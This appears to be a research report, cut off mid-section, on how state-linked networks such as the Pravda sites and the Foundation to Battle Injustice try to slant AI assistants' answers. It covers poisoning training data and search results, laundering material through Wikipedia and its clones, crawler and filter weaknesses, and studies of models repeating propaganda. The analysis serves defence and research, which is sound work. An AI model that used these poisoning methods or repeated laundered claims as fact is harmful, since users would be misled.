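# Gradual influence campaigns on AI assistants: how biased sources can slant their answers

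## What AI assistants draw on and how an answer can be slanted

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and most can also search the web. The model learned from text other people wrote, and web searches return pages other people published. Someone may therefore be able to change an assistant's answers by publishing in the right places, without any access to the company behind it.

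A gradual influence campaign tries to influence assistants' answers over months or years by adding material to what they learn from or look up. Governments, companies and political groups all have reasons to try. They usually want slant, which is a systematic lean towards one side of an issue, whether or not any statement is false. Some voters already turn to assistants for political information. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice.

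### From web page to answer

Governments disagree, for example, about what happened in Crimea in 2014. Russia annexed the peninsula from Ukraine that year and treats it as Russian territory, but Ukraine does not accept this. If a user asks an assistant what happened, its answer has several layers.

The oldest material an assistant draws on comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed the model a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If many pages describe an annexation of Crimea, the model becomes more likely to use that wording, and the same happens if enough pages describe a homecoming. In *The World as Viewed by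 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from web text that developers use for training, and found Russian outlets writing that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian outlets writing that "Russia annexed" it.

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Developers then remove duplicates and filter for quality, so a page's presence in the archive shows only that a developer could have trained on it.

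Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Most companies keep their training data secret, but the makers of the open model OLMo 3 published theirs, and Ceron and colleagues report how much was used at each stage. Pretraining used 4.05 terabytes of broad, lightly filtered text, then 180 gigabytes of more carefully selected text. Post-training used about 3 gigabytes of example dialogues and 810 megabytes of preference data, from which the model learns to favour one kind of answer over another.

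Those last datasets are small, but they shape how an assistant behaves, and developers could use them to teach a model to set out competing positions. Ceron and colleagues compared the stance of training documents with the stance of models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. In OLMo 3, post-training changed the strength of the model's political leanings but not their direction. Across the three model families in the study, the correlation between documents and answers averaged 0.88. That is an association over only eight issues, and only OLMo 3 had data for every training stage. The researchers did not alter the training data to test whether the models' answers would change.

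In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's training data directly. They gave Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, extra pretraining on Chinese-language documents, followed by standard post-training in English. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model without the extra documents answered that it is. After training on 64,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, the model answered that China is a democratic country. With the same quantity of general Chinese web text instead, it still answered "autocratic", which suggests that the articles' content, not just their language, changed the answer. Llama 2 is an old model with little Chinese in its original training, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how strong it is in a current product.

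The newest layer is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Engineers call this way of answering retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The assistant turns the Crimea question into one or more search queries, and a search system returns matching pages. Software places passages from those pages in the model's input beside the question. The model then writes a reply from the passages and from what it learned in training, often with links. There may be thousands of pages about Crimea, but the model receives only a handful, and the reader gets a one-paragraph reply.

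Li and colleagues tested how much the retrieved documents matter. They put 720 questions about 251 disputed territories to four models released in 2024, and varied the pool from which the system retrieved documents. With Wikipedia as the pool, the English answers agreed more often with Wikipedia's account of who holds the territory in seven of eight comparisons. With state media as the pool, agreement with Wikipedia's account fell in eight of sixteen comparisons, stayed level in six and rose in two. Answers to the same question in different languages differed most when the system read only English-language material written for foreigners by the government of the country whose language the user was writing in.

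Outsiders can add material at several points on this path. They can publish pages for crawlers to collect long before a model is trained on them. They can also work through sites that developers and search systems trust, such as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to a single pro-Russian network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Outsiders can rate answers as users, and companies can use those ratings in post-training. Some assistants store notes about a user and reread them in later conversations, so text that gets into the notes can influence those answers. Search is the fastest route, since a page can reach an answer soon after publication. It is also the easiest to block, because a company can exclude a domain at once. DFRLab sees no remedy short of retraining once a model has absorbed the text.

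### False claims, biased sources and slanted framing

Here are three invented answers to the question of what happened in Crimea in 2014. The first repeats a false claim.

> In March 2014 Crimea voted to join Russia in a referendum that the United Nations recognised as valid.

The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid. Anyone with access to the record can mark this answer wrong.

The next answer gets the events right and cites a biased source.

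> Russian troops took control of Crimea in early 2014, and Russia annexed it in March. Russia cited a local referendum, which the UN General Assembly declared invalid. Source: RT.

RT is a state-aligned source, meaning an outlet that a government owns, directs or reliably steers. The link sends readers to RT and gives it the standing of a reference work, even though the text above the link is fair. Counting citations alone would not distinguish this answer from one that linked to RT to refute it.

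The last answer contains no false statement and links to nothing.

> Crimea belonged to the Russian republic of the Soviet Union until 1954, when the Soviet leadership transferred it to the Ukrainian republic. Most of its residents speak Russian. In March 2014, weeks after Ukraine's elected president fled Kyiv, Crimea held a referendum. Official results showed about 97% in favour of joining Russia, and two days later Russia signed a treaty admitting the region.

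The answer leaves out the Russian soldiers who held the peninsula during the vote and the General Assembly's verdict. It starts in 1954, which makes the events of 2014 look like a return. This is an example of framing, which means choosing facts, words, order and emphasis in a way that makes one reading of an issue seem more natural than another. An answer that gave only the soldiers and the General Assembly's verdict, and omitted the Russian-speaking majority, would lean the other way.

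Every short answer has to leave facts out, so a single selective answer proves little. A checker can compare a false claim with the record and a link with a list of outlets, but judging a frame requires comparing the answer with other accurate answers the assistant could have given. Framing can still be measured. Li and colleagues had a program choose, from 19 yes-or-no questions, the ones that best separated Russian from Ukrainian articles on Crimea. For 93.9% of the articles in the sample, it chose the question of whether the article describes Crimea as part of Russia.

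### What makes a campaign gradual

A gradual campaign consists of many small additions. In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a large group of websites that repost pro-Kremlin material. DFRLab found that it held about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these had been in a single monthly release, they would have made up only about one page in 50,000.

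Such pages can have more influence on a narrow subject than that fraction suggests. In the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training collection, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. On those topics, a model has far less other text to learn from than the collection's total size suggests.

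Developers also train each new model on newer crawls, so material that accumulates between versions can show its effect only after the next release, when much else about the model has changed too. The training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab used for its tests, ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

Suppose researchers ask each new version of an assistant the Crimea question in a hundred different wordings. The first version writes "annexed" in 90 answers, the next in 80, and the one after that in 65. Any single answer with a softer verb would look like ordinary variation and pass a fact-check. Only a comparison across versions would reveal the shift, and it would not identify the cause, which could be a campaign, a changing web or a decision by the developer.

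Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, expect political skew to build up this way, as slanted text slowly becomes a normal part of the public web. They cite experiments on other problems as support. In one, replacing as little as 0.001% of medical training tokens with false text led to harmful answers that standard tests did not catch. They plausibly infer that a slow shift of political emphasis would work as efficiently as false medical text, but the experiment did not test this.

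### Data poisoning, data voids and LLM grooming

Data poisoning, a term from computer security, means deliberately placing material in a model's training data or in the sources it searches to change its behaviour. The attacker may have a political aim, or may only want the model to malfunction whenever a certain phrase appears.

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search engines. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the available relevant data "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Such voids can exist without any attacker. For example, far fewer people search for or write about "underwater basket weaving" than "basketball". Whoever publishes on a neglected subject can supply most of what a search finds, and the same gap can exist in an assistant's training data. One example is the Kremlin's false story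 about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which has few competitors because, as DFRLab notes, little non-Russian reporting on the subject exists.

Large language model (LLM) grooming is the mass publication of a narrative to get AI assistants to repeat it. The term comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, which the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group, released on 26 February 2025. The Pravda sites published enormous quantities of text, yet they had no search function, their scrolling often failed, and the one for American readers drew only 955 visits in December 2024. The group concluded that the sites were most likely meant for search-engine crawlers and the programs that collect training data.

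The group said that grooming uses similar techniques to search engine optimisation, the ordinary practice of making a page rank higher, but with malign intent. It regarded data poisoning as similar to grooming but less covert. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), however, treats "AI grooming" and "data poisoning" as the same thing. Under this report's definitions, grooming is a form of data poisoning carried out through open publication on a large scale.

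Grooming is defined partly by its aim, so finding a network's text in an assistant's answer doesn't prove that grooming took place. The American Sunlight Project inferred the aim from the design of the sites, and its report allowed for two other motives. The sites may also have been meant to saturate the internet so that more people would come across the material, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places. All three motives could be present at once. Researchers also disagree about whether grooming or data voids better explain why assistants sometimes repeat such material.

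### Slant that nobody aimed at AI

Some influence campaigns do seem to target AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), Heidi Hanhijärvi of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats describes Chinese networks of online influencers who post in volume about Xinjiang and Tibet. Hanhijärvi writes that one purpose of this posting is to gradually shift AI search toward pro-Chinese narratives, but the paper doesn't measure whether this works.

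Much other slant comes from text that nobody wrote to influence AI. Chinese state newspapers addressed Chinese readers long before chatbots existed, and Waight and colleagues believe that their influence on models has so far been unintentional. When the team asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. A later audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, reported in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, found that the less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power. A list of official outlets would miss most of the state media text that models learn from. Only 12% of the documents in CulturaX that matched such text came from a known government or news site, and the rest had spread by copying.

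Independent publishers can also change the mix of sources in web crawls by blocking crawlers. Among English-language state-media pages in these crawls, Li and colleagues found that the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The last steep rise began in late 2024, mostly because independent publishers barred crawlers from their sites. Their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less. The exact figures depend on how outlets are classified. The team applied 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only about 0.2% of all English pages in the latest crawl.

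Law can have a similar effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical paper for an open multilingual model, explains why its developers specially filtered Russian-language data. It cites the networks that deliberately spread propaganda, as well as Russian law, which suppresses competing views on topics such as the war in Ukraine. Because of that law, ordinary Russian web text on those topics is one-sided even where no campaign has influenced it.

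## How campaigns publish material for machines to read

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network became widely known through *Portal Kombat* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. The investigators began with one French-language site, looked for others with matching server addresses, page code and browser icons, and found at least 193. The oldest dated from 2013 and mostly carried harmless local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41, in Russian and aimed at Ukrainian towns, appeared in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. In June 2023 the operators opened five portals for Western countries, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

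The sites published only material copied from elsewhere. Software collected posts from Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, along with dispatches from Russian news agencies and notices from official bodies. For the Western portals it also machine-translated agency reports, and one French page called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column". The five portals published 152,464 articles in under three months, or about 1,700 a day. The operators themselves picked suitable sources for each country, including a Telegram channel for France that had 474 subscribers.

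*A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, tracked the 25 Telegram channels that the Pravda network's sites for Spain referenced most. Nearly a third of the channels' posts reached a Pravda site, usually within five to ten minutes. In May 2025, 16 of these channels accused President Macron of hiding a bag of cocaine on a train to Kyiv. At that speed, a rumour can appear on a page that looks like news before any newsroom has checked it.

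Few people read the material. The five Western portals averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The French one had only 10,700, and its Telegram channel had 119 subscribers. The sites ranked high in search engines only for unusual queries. VIGINUM found that the French portal was not among the first results for "France Ukraine" but came top of Google for "leader palestine syndicate", a phrase with much less competition.

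Exposure did not stop the network. Within weeks, fact-checkers from the European Digital Media Observatory found it growing in the EU (*Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*, 2024). A year later, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) described several hundred portals. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst linked them to TigerWeb, an IT firm in Crimea (*The Pravda Network*, DFRLab). The EU sanctioned TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025. Nine months later, DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that material from sanctioned Russian outlets was still easy to reach inside the EU, partly because the network reposts it.

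The usual figure for the Pravda network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024, which Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The figure may be an estimate based on a publishing rate. According to Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*, the American Sunlight Project had put the rate at 20,000 or more articles every 48 hours, or about 3.65 million a year. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counts more than 3.7 million articles across the network, excluding some of the sites aimed at Ukraine. The two figures are consistent only if most of the articles date from 2024 or the excluded sites published a great deal. In either case, the network has published millions of articles, and its largest targets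 are France and Germany.

Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed the German portal in 2026. The portal had published over 800,000 articles in three years, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. That averages more than 700 a day, but the pace had fallen to about 100 by June 2026. About 80% of the sources were Telegram channels. Some belonged to Russian state media such as RT, and others had names like "Lame Duck". The articles praised Russia and portrayed Germany as a country in economic crisis and decline. Bews concluded that the operators publish mainly for chatbots rather than people. When the journalists put 30 queries to chatbots, the answers cited the network in two cases, but 30 queries are too few to establish a rate.

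### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

The Pravda sites copy other people's material in bulk. The Foundation to Battle Injustice works on a smaller scale and publishes what it presents as its own investigations. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. It looks like a human rights charity, but the United States and the EU have sanctioned it.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine that the British think tank Demos published in July 2026, used the foundation as a case study. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means shaping web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or summarise it. The team examined how the operators had set up their web pages, then tested what language models did with the claims.

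The lead author, Miller, gives the main figures in his own article in *AI Manipulation* (2026). On 98% of the pages the team audited, the settings let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The text was dense with statistics, rarely hedged, and full of invented chains of attribution. Miller says models mistake these features for signs of authority. Citations of the foundation's material used 437 different links across a group of sites that reinforced one another. The report's term for this is "synthetic laundering". Someone looking for a second and third source to check a claim would find them, but they would all lead back to the same operation.

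The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, German and French. They collected 3,000 responses from five models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. They judged that 16.6% of the responses served the operation's aim by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. A further 30.9% dealt with the claims without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that another 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

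Some of the failures were glaring. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cited an article by the foundation as evidence for a claim that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. Mistral Small 3.2 supported a claim that President Zelensky's circle was mining cryptocurrency at the expense of the power grid.

These percentages apply when somebody asks about a claim the foundation has already made. Few people ask whether Ukraine turns dead soldiers into meat products, and hardly anyone except the foundation has written about it, so the test focused on questions where models are weakest. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired its model in the study, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished its raw models from its finished product, which has reasoning and context scanning built in. The 16.6% is therefore a poor guide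 to what an ordinary user of a current assistant would see.

In flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a security blogger went further, calling the prompts leading and arguing that the test could not distinguish retrieval from memory. Miller and colleagues blame retrieval, but a model might also have learned the claims in training. Citations in an answer suggest that the system fetched pages, but they do not show where each sentence came from. Asking the same questions with web search off would have helped separate the two explanations. The blogger also finds it suspicious that NewsGuard got exactly 16.6% in a 2025 test on Australian elections, but a coincidence between two different tests is weak evidence against either.

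### Wikipedia and its imitations

Campaigns can also gain authority by getting their material onto a site that already has it. On 22 December 2023, someone created a French Wikipedia article about Operation Prosperity Guardian, a naval mission in the Red Sea. VIGINUM found that a user added two articles from the French Pravda portal as sources the next day. Both articles had originated as posts on pro-Russian Telegram channels.

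DFRLab later counted nearly 2,000 Wikipedia links to the network, but the links do not show who added them. Some of the editors may work for the campaign, while others may sympathise with it or mistake a Pravda page for a local news site. In the same investigation, DFRLab found Pravda pages cited in Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and attach to other people's posts.

Wikipedia's editors can remove such links, but an operator who copies the encyclopaedia doesn't have to deal with those editors. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report published in June 2026, described 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin disinformation. According to a planning paper on Germany dated January 2026, the firm had already created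 200,000 web pages. The paper set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. A month before the Bloomberg report, the German news site t-online had read documents about the same kind of project. As summarised in Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026), they describe a fake German-language Wikipedia that the operators hoped ChatGPT and similar services would draw on.

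The agency proposed a Wikipedia clone for Armenia, which held an election in June 2026. The site would be hosted in Turkey to hide its origin. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and add their own links and passages to them, including passages about invented crimes by a leading politician. Most of the text would be accurate because it would come from Wikipedia, so the altered parts might be harder for a reader or a filter to spot.

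The files appear genuine. Most carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers judged them authentic from their content and style. The reporters used historical internet records to confirm that all 42 websites visible in the operation's publishing software had existed, almost all at one Russian address. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which the hosting provider suspended on 9 June. Other websites, run by a group that works with the agency, credited one of the three for pictures that were also available from Wikipedia or stock libraries, which made an unknown site look like a source that others rely on.

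It is unclear whether these efforts will work. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that a Wikipedia clone could last without many editors to keep it up to date. An outside firm also cannot train ChatGPT in the ordinary sense. By "train", the agency may mean getting pages into crawls and search results, or pasting articles into chats, or it may just be using a phrase that impresses clients. The agency has reason to make large promises, because it reports to officials in numbers. In one of its own assessments, it credited a false story about Zelensky buying flats in Dubai with 86 million views.

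### Contracts that name AI answers

Like Russia's contractors, a firm working for Israel has written AI into its plans. In September 2025, Clock Tower X registered as an agent of Israel under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, an American law that requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to disclose it. Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, runs the firm. Sludge reported in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) that the contract came through the advertising group Havas and was worth $6 million up to the end of the year.

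Under this contract, the firm had to produce websites and content to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* quotes the same clause from the Justice Department filing, alongside one requiring monthly search engine optimisation. The clause requires framing but doesn't specify any particular claim. But most of the contract concerned human audiences. At least 80% of the content was for young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a minimum of 50 million impressions a month.

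The firm's sites became busier when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, publishing hundreds of pages in the first weeks. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports that within days of the attack, the sites were publishing articles that described Iranians as celebrating the strikes and linked anti-war protesters to the Chinese Communist Party.

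Unlike the Russian operations, Clock Tower X's campaign discloses its client. In February 2026 the firm filed a sample page from a site called Allyvia (Clock Tower X, 2026). The page argues for a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel, and a line at the bottom names the firm and its client, the State of Israel. An assistant that paraphrases two sentences from the middle of the page might leave that line out, and the user would get the argument without the disclosure.

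The work continues on a larger budget. In June 2026 Clock Tower X filed a new agreement under which Havas pays it $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. The agreement has no clause about GPT and lists the payments as digital advertising. The firm describes the work as a campaign against antisemitism in the United States. The filings therefore don't show how much of the new money, if any, is spent on influencing AI answers. The U.S. Department of Justice received new samples of the firm's material every few days through July.

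Companies now sell this kind of service openly. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes an investigation by Chinese state television into a tool called Liqing. Researchers used it to publish reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker, and within hours chatbots were recommending the product. Such tools cost about $520 to $4,765 for three months. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the wider GEO industry and accuses none of them of working for hostile states. Demos worries that a government could easily buy or copy what these companies have learned.

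### Whether machines are the intended readers

The contract and the leaked plans state the aim. For the Pravda network and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, researchers have had to infer it from the websites.

The American Sunlight Project drew that inference from Pravda's huge output and neglected pages, and Bews reached the same conclusion. NewsGuard called influence over chatbots the network's main goal. An article in Lawfare, an American law and security outlet, argues more broadly that outlets which disguise the origin of state propaganda and optimise it for search often do so mainly to get false claims into AI models.

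But a publisher who wanted only to rank well in search engines would build a similar network. VIGINUM saw the automation, copying and low traffic in 2023, and explained the design as an effort to reach a wide audience through search. Much of the network is also older than the chatbots it supposedly targets. The operators began registering the 41 sites for Ukrainian towns in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of those sites have the same layout as the later Western portals. Shevchenko had worked in web development and search optimisation since about 2010, according to a biography that Centrum.cz cites. The operators may have noticed later that the network could also influence chatbots. The expansion of 2024 would fit that explanation, but it would fit a plan to reach more countries equally well.

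There are also signs that the operators still want human readers. In research for the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media, Aksyonova found that pages on the German portal now invite visitors to subscribe to its channel on Max, a Russian messaging app. DFRLab has said that the operators aim to reach a wider audience and evade sanctions. If the EU blocks RT's website, people can still read the same article on a Pravda page. The sites' low traffic may simply mean that they have failed to attract their intended readers.

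The foundation's page settings are almost no evidence of what its operators wanted, because ordinary newsrooms use the same setting. The setting behind the 98% figure, max-snippet:-1, allows search engines to show an excerpt of any length. flyingpenguin points out that a common plugin for WordPress, the software behind much of the web, adds it automatically, and that Demos's own page about the report has it. Euronews' *Forscher warnen* (2026), which presented the findings to German readers, has it too, as does *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation of Russian disinformation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV. The linked sites are better evidence of deliberate deception, but search optimisers were building rings of sites that cite each other long before language models existed.

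Bernhard's investigation shows how easily using AI to write articles can be confused with publishing articles for AI to read. It uses data that hackers took from the computers of John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer in Russia who works for the operation known as Storm-1516. The data includes a reconstruction of Dougan's own program, which uses AI to mass-publish false articles. This is strong evidence of AI being used as a writing tool. However, a campaign can use AI to write for people, and it can also copy articles by hand in the hope that a crawler will collect them.

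Critics of the theory that Pravda was aimed at AI systems often cite a 2025 audit, which found that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims far less often than NewsGuard had reported. The Cipher Brief replies that the audit came 14 months before the Social Design Agency leak, which showed Russian operators explicitly targeting AI systems. Neither point settles what Pravda's operators intended. The audit measured whether the campaign worked, and a campaign can fail to do what its operators intended. The leak concerns a different organisation from TigerWeb, so it is only indirect evidence of TigerWeb's plans. It does make the theory more plausible than it was in early 2025, because it shows that the idea was circulating among firms that work for the Kremlin.

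Researchers could get better evidence of whether the operators meant to target AI by comparing the campaign sites with ordinary news sites of similar size and software, and looking for features that only AI crawlers would use. They could also check whether the operators changed those features after chatbots became popular. Internal messages from TigerWeb would be even more useful. The operators' intent matters less to an assistant's users than it does for sanctions or a court case, because many assistants find their sources through web search, and a page built to rank in a search engine can reach those assistants even if its publisher never thought about AI.

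## How published material gets into training data

A web page can influence a model through training only if a crawler fetches it, extraction software recovers its text and the developer's filters keep it. Campaign operators don't control these steps, but they can design their pages to get through them. Researchers have studied the steps mostly in open archives and datasets.

### Crawling

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. The archive announced in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) holds 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling. About 0.7 billion of those pages were at addresses the crawler had not visited before.

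The web is too large to fetch in full, so the crawler favours some sites. As Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, explains, it returns more often to sites with high harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others. The score for a site v is

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over every other site u,

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, and a site four links away adds a quarter. PageRank, an older measure, rewards links from important pages, and spammers can inflate it with rings of sites that link to each other. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to inflate in this way.

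That should limit the scores of networks whose sites mostly cite one another. But Burns also notes that one link from a site near the centre of the web can raise a score more than dozens of links from isolated sites. Wikipedia's links to Pravda pages may therefore matter more than the links between the network's own sites. Common Crawl began archiving the English Pravda site much faster in November 2024, and DFRLab thinks this was probably because the crawler had given the domain a higher rating.

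Site owners can also influence what a crawler takes. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but those run by the main AI companies generally do. The English Pravda site has both a robots.txt file and a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes the whole site easy to collect.

Many news organisations bar AI crawlers from their sites. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared about 3,200 reputable news sites with about 500 misinformation sites. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

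The training data has changed over the same period. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined FineWeb, a large open dataset made from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They don't claim that blocking caused the fall. Both studies depend on ratings from one organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check.

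### Pages that look empty to a crawler

Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, without running its scripts. This has accidentally kept some propaganda out of the archive. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. The firms' sites use a script to load each article after a visitor's browser opens the page. DFRLab checked several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them.

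The same domains also carried paid press releases, whose text was in the ordinary page code. One, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. DFRLab got Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base to reproduce that release almost word for word.

Online advertisements fail as a route into training data for a similar reason. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. They found only an empty placeholder in 92.9% of the slots, and no text advertisements in any of them. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some crawlers do. Most slots filled, but usually with a frame that the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. A few slots added text to the page, but advertisers had written none of it.

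The test covered advertisements that networks place automatically, but not sponsored articles. Publishers put sponsored articles into their own pages, so a crawler can presumably read them like any other article.

### Extracting and filtering the text

Extraction software strips out menus, buttons and other clutter and keeps what it identifies as the main text. In the benchmark *WCXB* (2026), a program called Resiliparse recovered 74.5% of the passages it should have, compared with 69.5% for another program, Trafilatura, but it also let through far more clutter. Some differences between programs are deliberate. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), Trafilatura is designed to capture lists, tables and comments, while an older program, jusText, focuses on full sentences. Whether readers' comments enter a training set therefore depends partly on which program the developer chose.

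Filters then discard most of what is left. They typically identify the language and apply rules about length, repetition and symbols, and sometimes use a small model to score quality. The Mozilla Foundation has criticised the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl for simplistic filters that often target only pornography or leftover text from website menus.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through copies of three public filtering pipelines. The pipeline for C4, an older Google dataset, kept 15.3% of the pages, and the FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7%. The DCLM-baseline pipeline, which relies on a strict quality model, kept 0.2%. Only 28.1% of the sample was in English, and many pages failed simply because they were in another language.

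None of these filters checks whether a text is true. Zhang and colleagues tested them with text from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers fluent text containing deliberate errors. In a sample checked by hand, 69.6% of the text documents had at least one error. C4's pipeline kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1%. Used alone, DCLM-baseline's quality model scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above the threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages, so the pipeline's low figure does not mean that the model detected the errors. If fluent text with errors can pass these filters, accurate but one-sided articles should pass them too.

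Language filters sort text by language as well as removing some of it, and a campaign can make up a much larger share of the text in a small language. Li and colleagues found that state media of all kinds supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. The share was 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text.

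### Duplicates and rewriting

Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes computing power and makes models more likely to memorise it. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the dataset many times. Li and colleagues calculated that removing duplicates across the whole collection would have cut the number of state-media articles they found from 118 million to 58 million.

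Deduplication within each month's crawl removes only some of a copying network's posts. If ten Pravda sites post the same text in one month, about one copy should remain. Machine translations would all remain because their wording differs, and so would copies from later months.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase documents in the style of Wikipedia. In 300 of the documents, they had planted a claim that one company or product was better than a rival, and the claim survived in 65.3% of them. Random characters, which an attacker might use to make a model produce nonsense, survived in only 1.2% of the documents that contained them. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so it removes meaningless strings but usually keeps an opinion. It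 also changes the wording, which would make the opinion harder to trace to its source.

### The odds for a single comment

Graf and colleagues combined these steps into an estimate called HALFLIFE. It gives the probability that text which an outsider tries to place on someone else's page ends up in a training set:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that the outsider can add text to the page. P(captured) is the chance that added text is still there after crawling and extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that captured text passes the developer's filters.

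The team looked for public comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found them on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real websites, they used saved copies of pages and replaced the comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. Resiliparse, a tool that extracts text from web pages, kept 71.9% of these replacements.

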